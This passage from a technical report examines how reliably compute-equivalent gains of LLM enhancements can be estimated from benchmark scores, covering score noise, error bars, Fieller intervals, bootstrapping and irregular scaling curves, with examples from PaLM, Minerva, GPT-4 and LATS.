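If the gap were 18 points, the CEG would be about 150, and if it were 12, about 1,800. An error of 3 points is quite likely, because with 500 questions per model the standard error of the gap is about 3 points. The CEG also depends on the guess about compute. If GPT-4 took 20 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the CEG would be about 2,400, and if it took 5 times as much, about 66. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

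The gain of 39 points is itself doubtful. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions. The model scored 32% both with a plain prompt and with ReAct, a simpler method in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up. LATS scored 61%. A combined version, which first reasons from memory and looks things up if that fails, scored 71%, 39 points above the plain prompt.

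Davidson and colleagues subtracted ReAct's 32% from the combined version's 71% to get a gain of 39 points. Lifland and colleagues also give a gain of 39 points, but for LATS alone, and they give the combined version 49 points. They don't state their baseline, but both of their gains fit the 22.4% that Chen and colleagues measured for plain GPT-3.5. The two write-ups agree on 400 by coincidence, since they describe different versions of LATS and use different baselines.

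Other combinations are at least as reasonable. In the table, "plain" means GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with a plain prompt.

| Comparison | Gain (points) | Gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (points) | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined version against ReAct, as in Davidson and colleagues | 39 | 15 (plain) | 400 |
| LATS alone against the plain score from Chen and colleagues, as in Lifland and colleagues | 39 | 15 (plain) | 400 |
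| Combined version against the same plain score, as in Lifland and colleagues | 49 | 15 (plain) | 1,800 |
| LATS alone against the plain score from Zhou and colleagues | 29 | 15 (plain) | 86 |
| LATS alone against ReAct | 29 | 10.6 (ReAct) | 540 |
| Combined version against ReAct | 39 | 10.6 (ReAct) | 4,800 |

The last two rows use the gap Chen and colleagues found when both models used ReAct, which is more consistent with a ReAct baseline. In the fourth row, both scores in the gain come from the same 100 questions, which is an advantage because the two papers' scores for plain GPT-3.5 differ by almost ten points.

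LATS also has an advantage over any plain model because it gets feedback on whether each attempt succeeded and can make up to 50 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues took the best of many ReAct attempts, ReAct's score rose to 38%, which cuts LATS's lead to 23 points.

We can be more confident that the gain on HotpotQA is above 10, if the compute estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are right. Even without the combined version, LATS scores 61%, while the best GPT-4 result in Chen and colleagues is 45%. This 16-point difference is larger than the ten-point discrepancy between the two test set-ups.

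### Why two points can't test the curve, and three barely can

With only two model sizes, no third point is available to check the fit of a two-parameter curve. For process supervision, a sigmoid from 0% to 100% gives a CEG of 7.4 and a power law in −log accuracy gives 6.7, close to the straight line's 8.3. This agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are right, because all three curves are smooth and would miss a sharp bend in performance between the two models.

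Suppose someone tested a third model halfway between the two models on the log scale, with about 14 times the smaller model's compute. The straight line predicts a score of 62%. Drawing lines between neighbouring points instead would give a CEG of 31 if the third model scored 55%, and 3.8 if it scored 68%. The two original scores are equally compatible with both results.

Three model sizes allow only one check on a two-parameter curve. If the sizes are evenly spaced in log compute, the middle score on a straight line equals the average of the other two. In the earlier sigmoid example, three of the models scored 31.8%, 43.0% and 62.5%, so the middle score was 4.1 points below that average. On a 500-question benchmark, a deviation would have to exceed about 5 points to be statistically significant. The check would therefore probably miss the curvature, even though a straight line gives a CEG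 of 6.6 instead of the true 10.

Davidson and colleagues set a minimum of three model sizes but used only two for process supervision, LATS, and their second estimate of chain-of-thought prompting.

### Getting more data points

The best remedy is to evaluate more sizes from the same family, if they exist, since this takes no new pretraining. The most useful sizes score just below and just above the enhanced model. For process supervision, one model halfway between the existing two on a log scale would narrow the possible range from a factor of 200 to a factor of 14.

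Training smaller models is often feasible because, at the same number of tokens per parameter, a model a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the compute. But small models often score near chance, and outsiders may not have the data and training recipe needed to match the rest of the family. Small models also can't help much when the enhanced score is above every plain score, as with verification and LATS.

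Intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, provide extra points without any more training. But they usually score too low because they are saved before the learning rate drops at the end of a run. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. While it is high, the updates keep overshooting, and the loss stays above what the model could reach. Lowering it lets the parameters settle and the loss fall quickly.

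Using unfinished checkpoints can make the CEG too low or too high, depending on how one uses them. Suppose a finished model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 50%, and a finished model trained with 10²¹ FLOP would score 30%. An enhancement that adds 14 points to the larger model has a CEG of 5. If a checkpoint at 10²¹ FLOP scores only 26%, the line from the checkpoint to the finished model is too steep and gives a CEG of 3.8. If both points on the line are instead unfinished checkpoints that score 4 points too low, the line has the right slope but is too low, which gives a CEG of 7.9.

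One can reduce this bias by training each checkpoint a little further with a falling learning rate and counting the extra compute. An early checkpoint of a large model will still have been trained on few tokens for its size. If the finished model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a checkpoint a tenth of the way through was trained on only 2, almost as few as PaLM 540B.

### Borrowing a slope or reporting a range

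One could borrow the slope of a similar benchmark that has scores at more model sizes, but benchmarks on similar subjects can have very different slopes. For the three PaLM models, the log-linear slope is 28.6 points per tenfold increase in compute on GSM8K, 20.1 on MMLU-STEM and 4.0 on MATH. A 14-point gain would correspond to a CEG of 3, 5 or about 3,000, depending on the slope. Borrowing is safer when the same plain models score about equally well on both benchmarks, and when the borrowed slope correctly predicts the score gap between the two sizes tested on the original benchmark.

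The remaining option is to report only the range between two sizes, which doesn't depend on the choice of curve. For process supervision, the range is 1 to 200, which is too wide to be very useful, so it's reasonable to add that straight-line interpolation gives about 8. For Minerva 8B with voting on GSM8K, the range of 1 to 7.75 is fairly informative. When the enhanced score is above every plain score, as with LATS on HotpotQA, the range has only a lower end, and "more than 10" is a better headline figure than 400.

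## Noise in the scores and error bars on the gain

The calculations so far mostly treat each benchmark score as exact, but a second run of the same test would give slightly different scores, and therefore a different compute-equivalent gain.

### Where the errors come from

| Source of error | What would differ if someone repeated the work | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of questions | Another set of equally good questions would be slightly easier or harder | More questions, and the same questions for every model |
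| Sampled answers | The model would answer some of the same questions differently | Averaging several answers to each question |
| Prompt and scoring code | Another team would format prompts or extract answers differently | One set-up for every model |
| Training seed | A model trained from another random start would score differently | Averaging over training runs or late checkpoints |
| Training compute | Another estimate for an undisclosed run would differ | Families with published figures |
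| Form of the curve | Another reasonable curve would reach the enhanced score elsewhere | More model sizes near the enhanced score |

People often confuse the noise from the choice of questions with the noise from the model's varying answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates them with the law of total variance, under which the variance of a score is the variance between questions plus the average variance between repeated answers to one question. Running the same benchmark ten times measures only the second part, because the questions never change, and averaging the repeated answers reduces only that part.

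In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6, so two-thirds of the total variance comes from sampling the answers. Averaging $K$ answers per question multiplies the total variance by $(1+2/K)/3$. Four answers per question halve it, and adding more can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

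In Miller's example, setting the model's sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words) to zero doesn't reduce the total variance. The model then answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, so the variance between questions triples to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one random answer per question.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied the noise from training by training 20 models of about 1 billion parameters, varying only the random initialization in ten of them and only the order of the data in the other ten. When these models' scores differed a lot on a benchmark, a single model's score also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of its training. Researchers can therefore estimate this noise from one run's checkpoints instead of training several models.

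For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the standard deviation of the GSM8K score over the last 30 checkpoints was 15.3% of the score. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 2.4%. On HumanEval, it fell from 12.4% to 3.7% between the same two sizes. If a 32-billion-parameter model scores 60% on GSM8K, a standard deviation of 2.4% of the score is 1.4 percentage points.

Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces this noise. When Heineman and colleagues did so for the small models in a scaling-law fit, the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's GSM8K result fell from 7.46% to 3.85%. Averaging helped on 20 of 30 tasks, but on HumanEval the error rose from 7.71% to 8.85%.

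Those errors are for a smoother measure than accuracy, the probability a model assigns to the text of the correct answer. Predictions of accuracy on GSM8K were much worse. But a smoother measure can't simply replace accuracy in a CEG, because majority voting, for example, raises accuracy without changing the probability of any text.

Since $\log_{10}\text{CEG} = \log_{10}C' - \log_{10}C$, an error in the base model's compute, $C$, carries over directly to the gain. If the true $C$ is twice the assumed value and the curve is right, the true gain is half the reported one. For GPT-4, Lifland and colleagues used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but also fitted an alternative curve with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to allow for fine-tuning.

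### The standard error of a score

If a model answers $n$ independent questions once each and gets a fraction $p$ right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This binomial formula accounts for noise from both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 28.4% has a standard error of 1.2 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

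The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. On real results for such a benchmark, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.62 when allowing for the groups. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

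The formula also leaves out noise from training. Heineman and colleagues found that 300 questions from ARC-Easy gave steadier scores between checkpoints than an automatically generated benchmark with about 30,000 questions. So a larger benchmark doesn't necessarily give a better baseline curve.

### From an error in the score to an error in the gain

As in the earlier sigmoid example, an error in the enhanced score shifts $\log_{10}C'$ by that error divided by the slope $b$. The base model's compute stays the same, so

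$$\text{SE}(\log_{10}\text{CEG}) \approx \frac{\text{SE}(p^*)}{b}.$$

An additive error on a log scale becomes a multiplicative error on the original scale. For example, a standard error of 0.3 in base-10 log units corresponds to a factor of $10^{0.3}$, or about 2, in either direction. The same noise in the score produces a larger factor when the curve is flatter.

The PaLM and Minerva scores show how much the slope matters. The table includes only the sampling error in Minerva 8B's enhanced score and assumes the log-linear fit is exact.

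| Benchmark | Questions | Enhanced score | Standard error (points) | Slope | One standard error in the CEG | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with voting | 1,319 | 28.4% | 1.2 | 28.6 | Factor of 1.11 | Factor of 1.2 each way |
| MATH, without voting | 5,000 | 14.1% | 0.5 | 4.0 | Factor of 1.33 | Factor of 1.7 each way |
| OCWCourses, without voting | 272 | 7.7% | 1.6 | 3.0 | Factor of 3.4 | Factor of 11 each way |

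On GSM8K, sampling error is only about a tenth of the gain. The choice of curve mattered far more, since the earlier estimates ranged from 5.6 to 11.3. MATH has the smallest standard error in the table, but its flat curve makes its relative error three times that of GSM8K. OCWCourses has both a flat curve and few questions.

### Using the same questions for every model

If the baseline curve passes through the base model's own score, as lines between neighbouring points do, the gain depends on the difference $p^*-p$. The base and enhanced models usually answer the same questions, and an unusually easy set raises both scores. Part of the error therefore cancels:

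$$\text{SE}(p^*-p) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(p^*)^2 + \text{SE}(p)^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}(p^*)\,\text{SE}(p)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

In the invented example from the start, an enhancement lifts a model's score from 40% to 54%, the slope is 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the gain is 5. With 500 questions and independent errors, the 14-point difference has a standard error of 3.1 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.5 to 10. If the two models' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval runs from 3.0 to 8.2. Calculating this narrower interval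 only requires keeping the per-question results.

Averaging several answers per question reduces the standard error further, because pairing doesn't remove the noise from sampling answers. On HumanEval, Wang puts the standard error of the score difference between two typical models at 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging.

### GPT-4's four scores on HumanEval

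Noise is a much bigger problem for HumanEval than for GSM8K, mainly because of prompts and scoring. Lifland and colleagues fitted a sigmoid running from 0% to 100% to eleven models' scores. They report $k$ = 1.164 and $x_0$ = 3.600 but don't state the unit of compute. Refitting the scores by least squares gives the same values if $x$ is $\log_{10}$ of compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The odds of a correct answer therefore rise by a factor of $e^{1.164}$, or 3.2, for each tenfold increase in compute, and the curve reaches 50% at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

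For plain GPT-4, they used 79%, the mean of the four published scores listed earlier. Inverting the curve at each of the four gives very different matching compute:

| Reported score for plain GPT-4 | Matching compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's assumed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| 80% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 |
| 82% | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 |
| 87% | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 |

The lowest and highest scores are 20 points apart, and the compute levels they correspond to differ by a factor of about 10. None of these results includes an enhancement, so the last column should be 1 throughout. Someone who fitted this curve and then tested an unenhanced GPT-4 with the fourth paper's set-up could report a gain of 8.5.

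Most of the spread must come from differences in the prompt, the scoring code or the version of GPT-4. All four papers used the same 164 problems, so the choice of questions can't explain it, and the randomness of sampled answers is too small. Even if all the binomial error came from sampling, the difference between 67% and 87% would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, less than a quarter of the 20-point gap. The standard error of a single paper's score doesn't include variation from the prompt, scoring code or model version.

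The GPT-4 score also affects other models' gains, because GPT-4 is the largest model on the curve. With GPT-4 at 79%, the fitted sigmoid gives GPT-3.5 with LATS, which scored 86.9%, a compute-equivalent gain of 84 times. Refitting the curve with GPT-4 at 67% raises the gain to about 280 times, and using 87% lowers it to about 45 times. Using the same evaluation set-up throughout would remove most of this uncertainty without adding benchmark questions.

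The eleven models' scores also scatter around the curve by about 8 points, partly because the models come from different families. Combined with the sampling error in the 86.9% score, this scatter gives the LATS gain a standard error of almost a factor of 3.

### Errors in the curve itself

Estimating compute from a score is a case of inverse prediction, also called calibration. Statisticians fit a curve that predicts $y$ from $x$, then use it to estimate the $x$ that produced a new $y$. The estimate is uncertain because both the new observation and the fitted curve contain errors.

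The delta method replaces the curve with its tangent at the estimate and adds the two errors. For a straight line $p = a + bx$, with $x$ measured on a log scale relative to the base model,

$$\text{SE}(\log_{10}\text{CEG}) \approx \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\text{SE}(p^*)^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{line}}(x^*)^2}.$$

The second term is the standard error of the line's height at the estimate $x^*$. That height is a weighted sum of the plain scores, so its error follows from theirs. On GSM8K, the three PaLM scores have weights of 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28 at the matching compute, and their sampling errors combine to 0.6 points. Combining this in quadrature with the enhanced score's error of 1.2 points gives 1.4 points. Dividing by the slope gives a standard error of 0.048 for the base-10 log of the gain. The 95% interval for the gain of 6.4 is 5.2 to 8.0.

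This calculation treats the errors in the four scores as independent. PaLM and Minerva answered the same questions, so the true interval is probably somewhat narrower.

### Fieller's interval

The delta method works well when the slope is much larger than its standard error. On GSM8K, the slope is 28.6 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points from sampling. When the slope is more uncertain, the delta method's linear approximation is inaccurate, and Fieller's interval is more reliable.

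Instead of putting an error bar around $x^*$, Fieller's method tests every possible $x$. It keeps those at which the enhanced score and the line's height are statistically compatible:

$$|p^* - a - bx| \le 1.96\sqrt{\text{SE}(p^*)^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{line}}(x)^2}.$$

The line's height becomes more uncertain the further $x$ is from the data, so the interval stretches further on that side. Here are both methods for Minerva 8B, using only sampling error:

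| Benchmark | Slope and its standard error | CEG | Delta method, 95% | Fieller, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with voting | 28.6 ± 0.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 to 8.0 | 5.2 to 8.0 |
| OCWCourses, without voting | 3.0 ± 0.9 | 70 | 2.9 to 1,700 | 5.2 to 35,000 |

The two methods agree on GSM8K, but on OCWCourses the delta method understates the largest plausible gain by a factor of 20. The slope there might be as low as 1.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, in which case reaching the enhanced score by scaling alone would take a very large increase in compute. The 272 questions therefore give little support to the published gain of 67 or to any other specific number.

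Fieller's interval can also be unbounded. Far from the data, the left side of the inequality grows at a rate proportional to the slope, and the right side at a rate proportional to 1.96 times the slope's standard error. If the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the right side grows faster, so all sufficiently large gains pass the test and the interval has no upper limit.

That is the correct answer to the question. If the plain scores don't clearly rise with compute, there may be no amount of compute that reaches the enhanced score. The delta method would still print a finite interval. The problem is likely on hard benchmarks, since Patel and colleagues note that small models' accuracies on hard reasoning tasks can be indistinguishable from one another. (A slope that is clearly negative raises different problems.)

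### What three models can say about scatter

The intervals above account only for chance in the choice of questions and in the models' answers. Trained models' scores also scatter around any simple curve, because training is partly random and because the curve has the wrong shape. Researchers usually allow for this by estimating the scatter from the distances between the fitted curve and the observed scores.

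Fitting a two-parameter line to three models leaves one degree of freedom, a single independent number from which to estimate the scatter. On GSM8K, the line misses the PaLM scores by 1.2, 2.3 and 1.1 points, which gives a typical scatter of 2.8 points. The misses could easily be small by luck, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96.

Fieller's interval for the GSM8K gain then runs from less than 0.001 to about 300, even if the enhanced score has no error. If PaLM 62B had scored 34% instead of 33%, a difference smaller than the standard error of its score, the slope would not have been statistically distinguishable from zero by this test, and the interval would have contained every possible gain.

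PaLM's GSM8K scores clearly rise with compute, from 4% to 57%. The interval is wide enough to include no rise at all because the calculation estimates the scatter from only three points. It could reasonably use an outside estimate of the scatter instead, for example from late checkpoints. A fourth model size would also narrow the interval considerably, because it cuts the multiplier from 12.7 to 4.3.

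### The bootstrap

A bootstrap replaces these formulas with simulation. Miller considers it unnecessary for an ordinary benchmark score, where the standard formula suffices, but worthwhile for complicated estimators. The compute-equivalent gain is complicated enough to justify a bootstrap because it is a ratio obtained by inverting a fitted curve.

A bootstrap over questions works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ questions at random from the benchmark's $n$ questions, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
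2. Recalculate every plain score and the enhanced score on that set.
3. Refit the baseline curve and calculate the gain.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gains.

The bootstrap scores every model on the same redrawn questions, so it accounts for the correlation between their scores. It also handles sigmoid fits and fitted ceilings without new algebra. If some redrawn data sets give no finite gain, the analysis should report their share, since dropping them would make the interval too narrow. When questions come in groups, the bootstrap should redraw whole groups.

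Resampling the benchmark questions to estimate error bars requires each model's result on each question, which papers rarely publish. One can instead simulate each score from its binomial distribution, but that loses the correlation between the scores of models tested on the same questions.

A bootstrap over models resamples the models with replacement to capture scatter around the curve. It can be informative with ten or more sizes, but it is nearly useless with three. Of the 27 equally likely ordered draws of three models, three contain only one model, repeated, so no line can be fitted. Another 18 contain two different models, and six contain all three.

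For PaLM on GSM8K, the log-linear fit can therefore give only four gains:

| Models drawn | Draws out of 27 | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| 62B and 540B | 6 | 5.1 |
| 8B and 62B | 6 | 5.6 |
| All three | 6 | 6.4 |
| 8B and 540B | 6 | 7.1 |
| One model only | 3 | None |

The resulting interval of 5.1 to 7.1 is far narrower than the interval of 0.001 to 300 that the same three models gave earlier, but simulation adds no information about untested models. Every redrawn fit is also a straight line, so the bootstrap can't reveal whether a straight line is the wrong shape.

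### Item-response fits

A percent-correct score weights every question equally, although some questions are much more informative about a model's ability than others. Item-response models, introduced earlier as an average of question-level sigmoids, use this difference to estimate ability more precisely with fewer questions.

In the version that Truong and colleagues use, a model's ability $\theta$ rises by $a$ for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a model has a probability $P_j$ of answering question $j$ correctly, and that question's steepness is $d_j$. If the questions' properties are known, the standard result for right-or-wrong answers is

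$$\text{SE}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2P_j(1-P_j)}}, \qquad \text{SE}(\log_{10}C') \approx \frac{\text{SE}(\theta)}{a}.$$

The sum is largest for steep questions that the model gets right about half the time. Fifty questions with a steepness of 1 give a standard error of 0.28 in ability if the model gets them right half the time, but 0.65 if it gets them right 95% of the time. It would take over 260 of the easier questions to bring the standard error down to 0.28. Truong and colleagues therefore choose each new question based on the model's answers so far.

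This could make it practical to test many model sizes and several answers per question. But the method produced no useful trend on three of the ten benchmarks: BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, so no choice of BoolQ questions could separate the models well.

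Truong and colleagues mainly tested whether the method ranks training data sets correctly, which is easier than recovering a model's compute. Their experiments also don't cover a problem that arises when estimating a CEG. The method assumes that each question's difficulty is the same for every model, but a calculator makes arithmetic questions easy and leaves others unchanged. The enhanced model's estimated ability would then depend on which fifty questions it got. Truong and colleagues caution that difficulties measured under one evaluation set-up may not transfer to another. It is safer to use item-response fits for the plain models and to score the enhanced model on the full benchmark.

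### How to report the uncertainty

Intervals should be calculated on the log scale and then converted back, because errors in a CEG are multiplicative. On OCWCourses, a gain of 70 with a standard error of a factor of 5 has a one-standard-error range of 14 to 350. Writing this as "70 ± 280" would include negative gains, which are impossible because a CEG is a ratio of two amounts of compute.

The squares of independent errors add on the log scale, so the largest error dominates the total. If the base model's compute were uncertain by a factor of 1.5 (0.176 on the log scale), combining that with the GSM8K estimate's standard error of 0.048 would give a total of 0.183, still a factor of about 1.5. For closed models with undisclosed compute, the number of benchmark questions therefore hardly affects the total error.

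Uncertainty about the form of the curve should be reported as a separate range, from the lowest to the highest result when the calculation is repeated with each curve that fits acceptably. These curves aren't random draws from a population, so the disagreement between them has no standard error. Adding it to the sampling error would falsely suggest that the combined range has a known probability of containing the true gain.

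For Minerva 8B with voting on GSM8K, the four fits that stay within the upper bound of 7.75 (three straight lines and a sigmoid) gave gains from 5.1 to 6.5, a spread similar to the sampling error. A suitable report would be "6.4 with a log-linear fit (95% interval for sampling error 5.2 to 8.0; other curves 5.1 to 6.5)". A single cautious range would run from the lowest to the highest limit of the four fits' sampling intervals, about 3.5 to 8.0.

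A bound from comparing two models also needs an error bar. The upper bound of 7.75 depends on Minerva's true score being below PaLM 62B's. The difference is 4.6 points, with a standard error of 1.8 if the errors are independent, so the bound is fairly secure. On OCWCourses, the lower bound of 67 depends on a 0.6-point difference with a standard error of 2.2, which is no evidence of a real difference.

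## Curves that are flat, fall or jump

A baseline curve gives one clear matching compute value only where scores without the technique rise with compute. On some benchmarks, these scores barely change, fall, dip and then recover, or stay near chance and then rise sharply. The formula usually still returns a number, but it can be very wrong and can even make a helpful technique look harmful.

### What each shape does to the estimate

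On a flat stretch of the curve, a small gain in score becomes a huge CEG because the calculation divides by the slope. An enhancement that adds 3 points has a CEG of 1.4 if plain scores rise by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, 32 if they rise by 2 points, and a million if they rise by half a point.

A flat stretch around the *base* model's score matters less, because the formula uses the curve only at the enhanced score. PaLM 8B scores below chance on MMLU-STEM, but Minerva 8B's 35.6% is in a range where the plain models' scores rise with size, so its CEG of about 5 is still reasonable.

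WebGPT may be a real case of a flat baseline. It is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a web browser, and it can also pick the best of several answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions, these additions improved the 760-million-parameter model more than scaling it up to 175 billion parameters did. Davidson and colleagues report a gain of more than 220, based on the ratio of compute between the two model sizes. But if larger GPT-3 models repeat the misconceptions almost as often as small ones, even a slight improvement would have produced the same figure. Davidson and colleagues warn that the highest CEGs may come from benchmarks where scaling helps little.

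With two plain models, the CEG is $r^{\,\text{gain}/\text{gap}}$. Where the curve falls, the larger model scores lower and the gap is negative, so a helpful enhancement has a CEG below 1 and a harmful one has a CEG above 1.

If the curve dips and recovers, several amounts of compute match the same score. Suppose plain models with 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP score 35%, 27%, 33% and 49%, and an enhancement raises the second model's score from 27% to 31%. Lines between neighbouring points reach 31% at both 10^20.5 and 10^21.67 FLOP, so the CEG is either 0.32 or 4.6. A developer considering scaling up the base model needs the 4.6. A log-linear fit through all four points gives 0.29. It also gives the unmodified base model a gain of 0.04 instead of 1, a clear sign that a straight line is the wrong curve.

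At a jump in the curve, very different score improvements can have almost the same CEG. Suppose plain scores stay at 5% up to 3 × 10²² FLOP, reach 70% at 4 × 10²² and then level off. For a base model with 10²² FLOP, an enhancement that lifts the score to 20% has a CEG of 3.2, and one that lifts it to 60% has a CEG of 3.8. Both CEGs are correct, but they don't reflect most of the difference between the two techniques. However, few model families have models so close together in compute. With plain scores only at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, straight-line interpolation would give CEGs of 1.7 and 7.0, and the apparent difference would come entirely from the interpolation.

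### The AQuA estimate of 0.05

AQuA is a set of algebra word problems with five answer options each. Davidson and colleagues used it to estimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting for a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model. They drew a line through the scores of that model and a 175-billion-parameter one without chain-of-thought prompting. The scores came from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The larger model scored lower than the smaller one, and the formula gave a CEG of 0.05.

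The ratio of the model sizes is 3.37, and 3.37^(−2.5) is about 0.05, so chain-of-thought prompting must have added about 2.5 times as many points as the plain score lost between the two sizes. Taken literally, the result means shrinking the model to 2.6 billion parameters would have helped as much as the prompting did. A plain model that small would more likely score near chance (20%).

Of the eight benchmarks that Lanham and colleagues tested, chain-of-thought prompting helps most on AQuA, where it raises the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 28% to 43%. Yet AQuA has the lowest CEG of the eight, an estimate that Davidson and colleagues call meaningless. The other seven CEGs are between 1.2 and 2.

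The table shows how the estimate would change with the larger model's plain score, assuming the prompting added 5 points to the smaller model's score.

| Change in plain score from 52B to 175B | CEG of a 5-point gain |
|---|---|
| +5 points | 3.4 |
| +2 points | 21 |
| +1 point | 430 |
| 0 | No finite value |
| −1 point | 0.002 |
| −2 points | 0.05 |

The CEG grows without limit as the gap shrinks toward zero, then jumps to near zero once the gap turns negative. A four-point change in one plain score can move the CEG from 21 to 0.05. AQuA's standard test set has only 254 questions, so a score of 28% would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and the larger model's lower score could easily be due to chance.

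Lifland and colleagues point out that inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, could make the CEG infinite. If plain scores keep falling as models grow, no larger model ever matches the enhanced score, so the required increase in compute is infinite. The fitted line does reach the enhanced score at a smaller size, which gives the 0.05. Neither value measures how useful the prompting is.

The opposite error is harder to spot because the result looks normal. On HellaSwag, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 71% to 66%, but the published CEG for the smaller model is 2. The prompting may have helped the smaller model. If it lowered that model's score too, the score without prompting must also have fallen with model size, so the two negative differences cancelled in the interpolation and gave a CEG above 1.

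### How common irregular curves are

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes two 2023 papers on inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues documented tasks on which performance gets worse with scale, and Wei and colleagues found tasks on which it gets worse at first and then recovers. These U-shaped results are a reason for caution about infinite CEGs, because if performance is still falling at the largest available models, it may rise again at a size nobody has tested.

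*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives the most systematic count of such curves. It sorts 46 tasks by how scores changed with scale, using results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several text collections. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, the trend was inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, absent or "breakthrough" (an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate).

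The 39% figure understates how often one can estimate a CEG. Lourie and colleagues, who were interested in extrapolation, counted a task as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the model's loss. A breakthrough task fails that test even though a sigmoid may interpolate its scores well. Adding questions might also make some of the noisy tasks usable, but the inverse, nonmonotonic and trendless tasks are the serious problem.

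The same task can also change type from one study to another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre and colleagues' work and in a study by Magnusson and colleagues. For the latter, they evaluated 200 checkpoints from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They highlight three tasks with different trends:

- CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. The two set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of answer options.
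- BoolQ scores showed no trend in the second study, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend emerged over the wider range in the first.
- MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed greatly.

An irregular curve may therefore result from the evaluation rather than the task. Lourie and colleagues excluded SIQA, one of the ten shared tasks, from their analysis because one version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct.

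Krajewski and colleagues wrote their later paper partly to dispute the claim that benchmark scores scale unreliably. Their simple power law predicted scores on twelve popular benchmarks with an average error of about two points. But they trained all the models with one recipe, and their main tests excluded scores close to chance. They also concede that scores on composite tasks, or tasks with a threshold for success, can look step-like or nonmonotone, and that fits can be brittle below a level of compute that varies by task.

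They also showed that training data alone can flatten a curve. When they trained a second set of models only on C4's web text, scores were more than ten points above chance on eight benchmarks, but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. An enhancement tested on GSM8K with those models would have no usable baseline curve, even though GSM8K scores scale well for models whose training data includes mathematics.

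The two papers are compatible, because many tasks can scale badly across the range of models that researchers usually test while a selection of popular benchmarks can still scale well with enough compute and consistent training. Benchmarks probably become popular partly because better models score higher on them. For a new benchmark, it is unwise to assume a smooth curve without plotting the plain scores.

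### Jumps created by exact-match scoring

Some jumps come from the scoring rule. Researchers call an ability "emergent" if models score no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that such emergence may be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains their argument that all-or-nothing measures such as exact match can jump while the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly.

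Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the score counts only answers with every token right, and errors are independent. If a model gets each token right with probability $q$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{20}$. In this invented example, the error rate per token halves with each tenfold increase in compute:

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Each token right | Whole answer right |
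|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 60% | 0.004% |
| 10²¹ | 80% | 1.2% |
| 10²² | 90% | 12% |
| 10²³ | 95% | 36% |
| 10²⁴ | 97.5% | 60% |

The last column looks like an ability that appears from nowhere around 10²² FLOP, but nothing sudden happens to the model.

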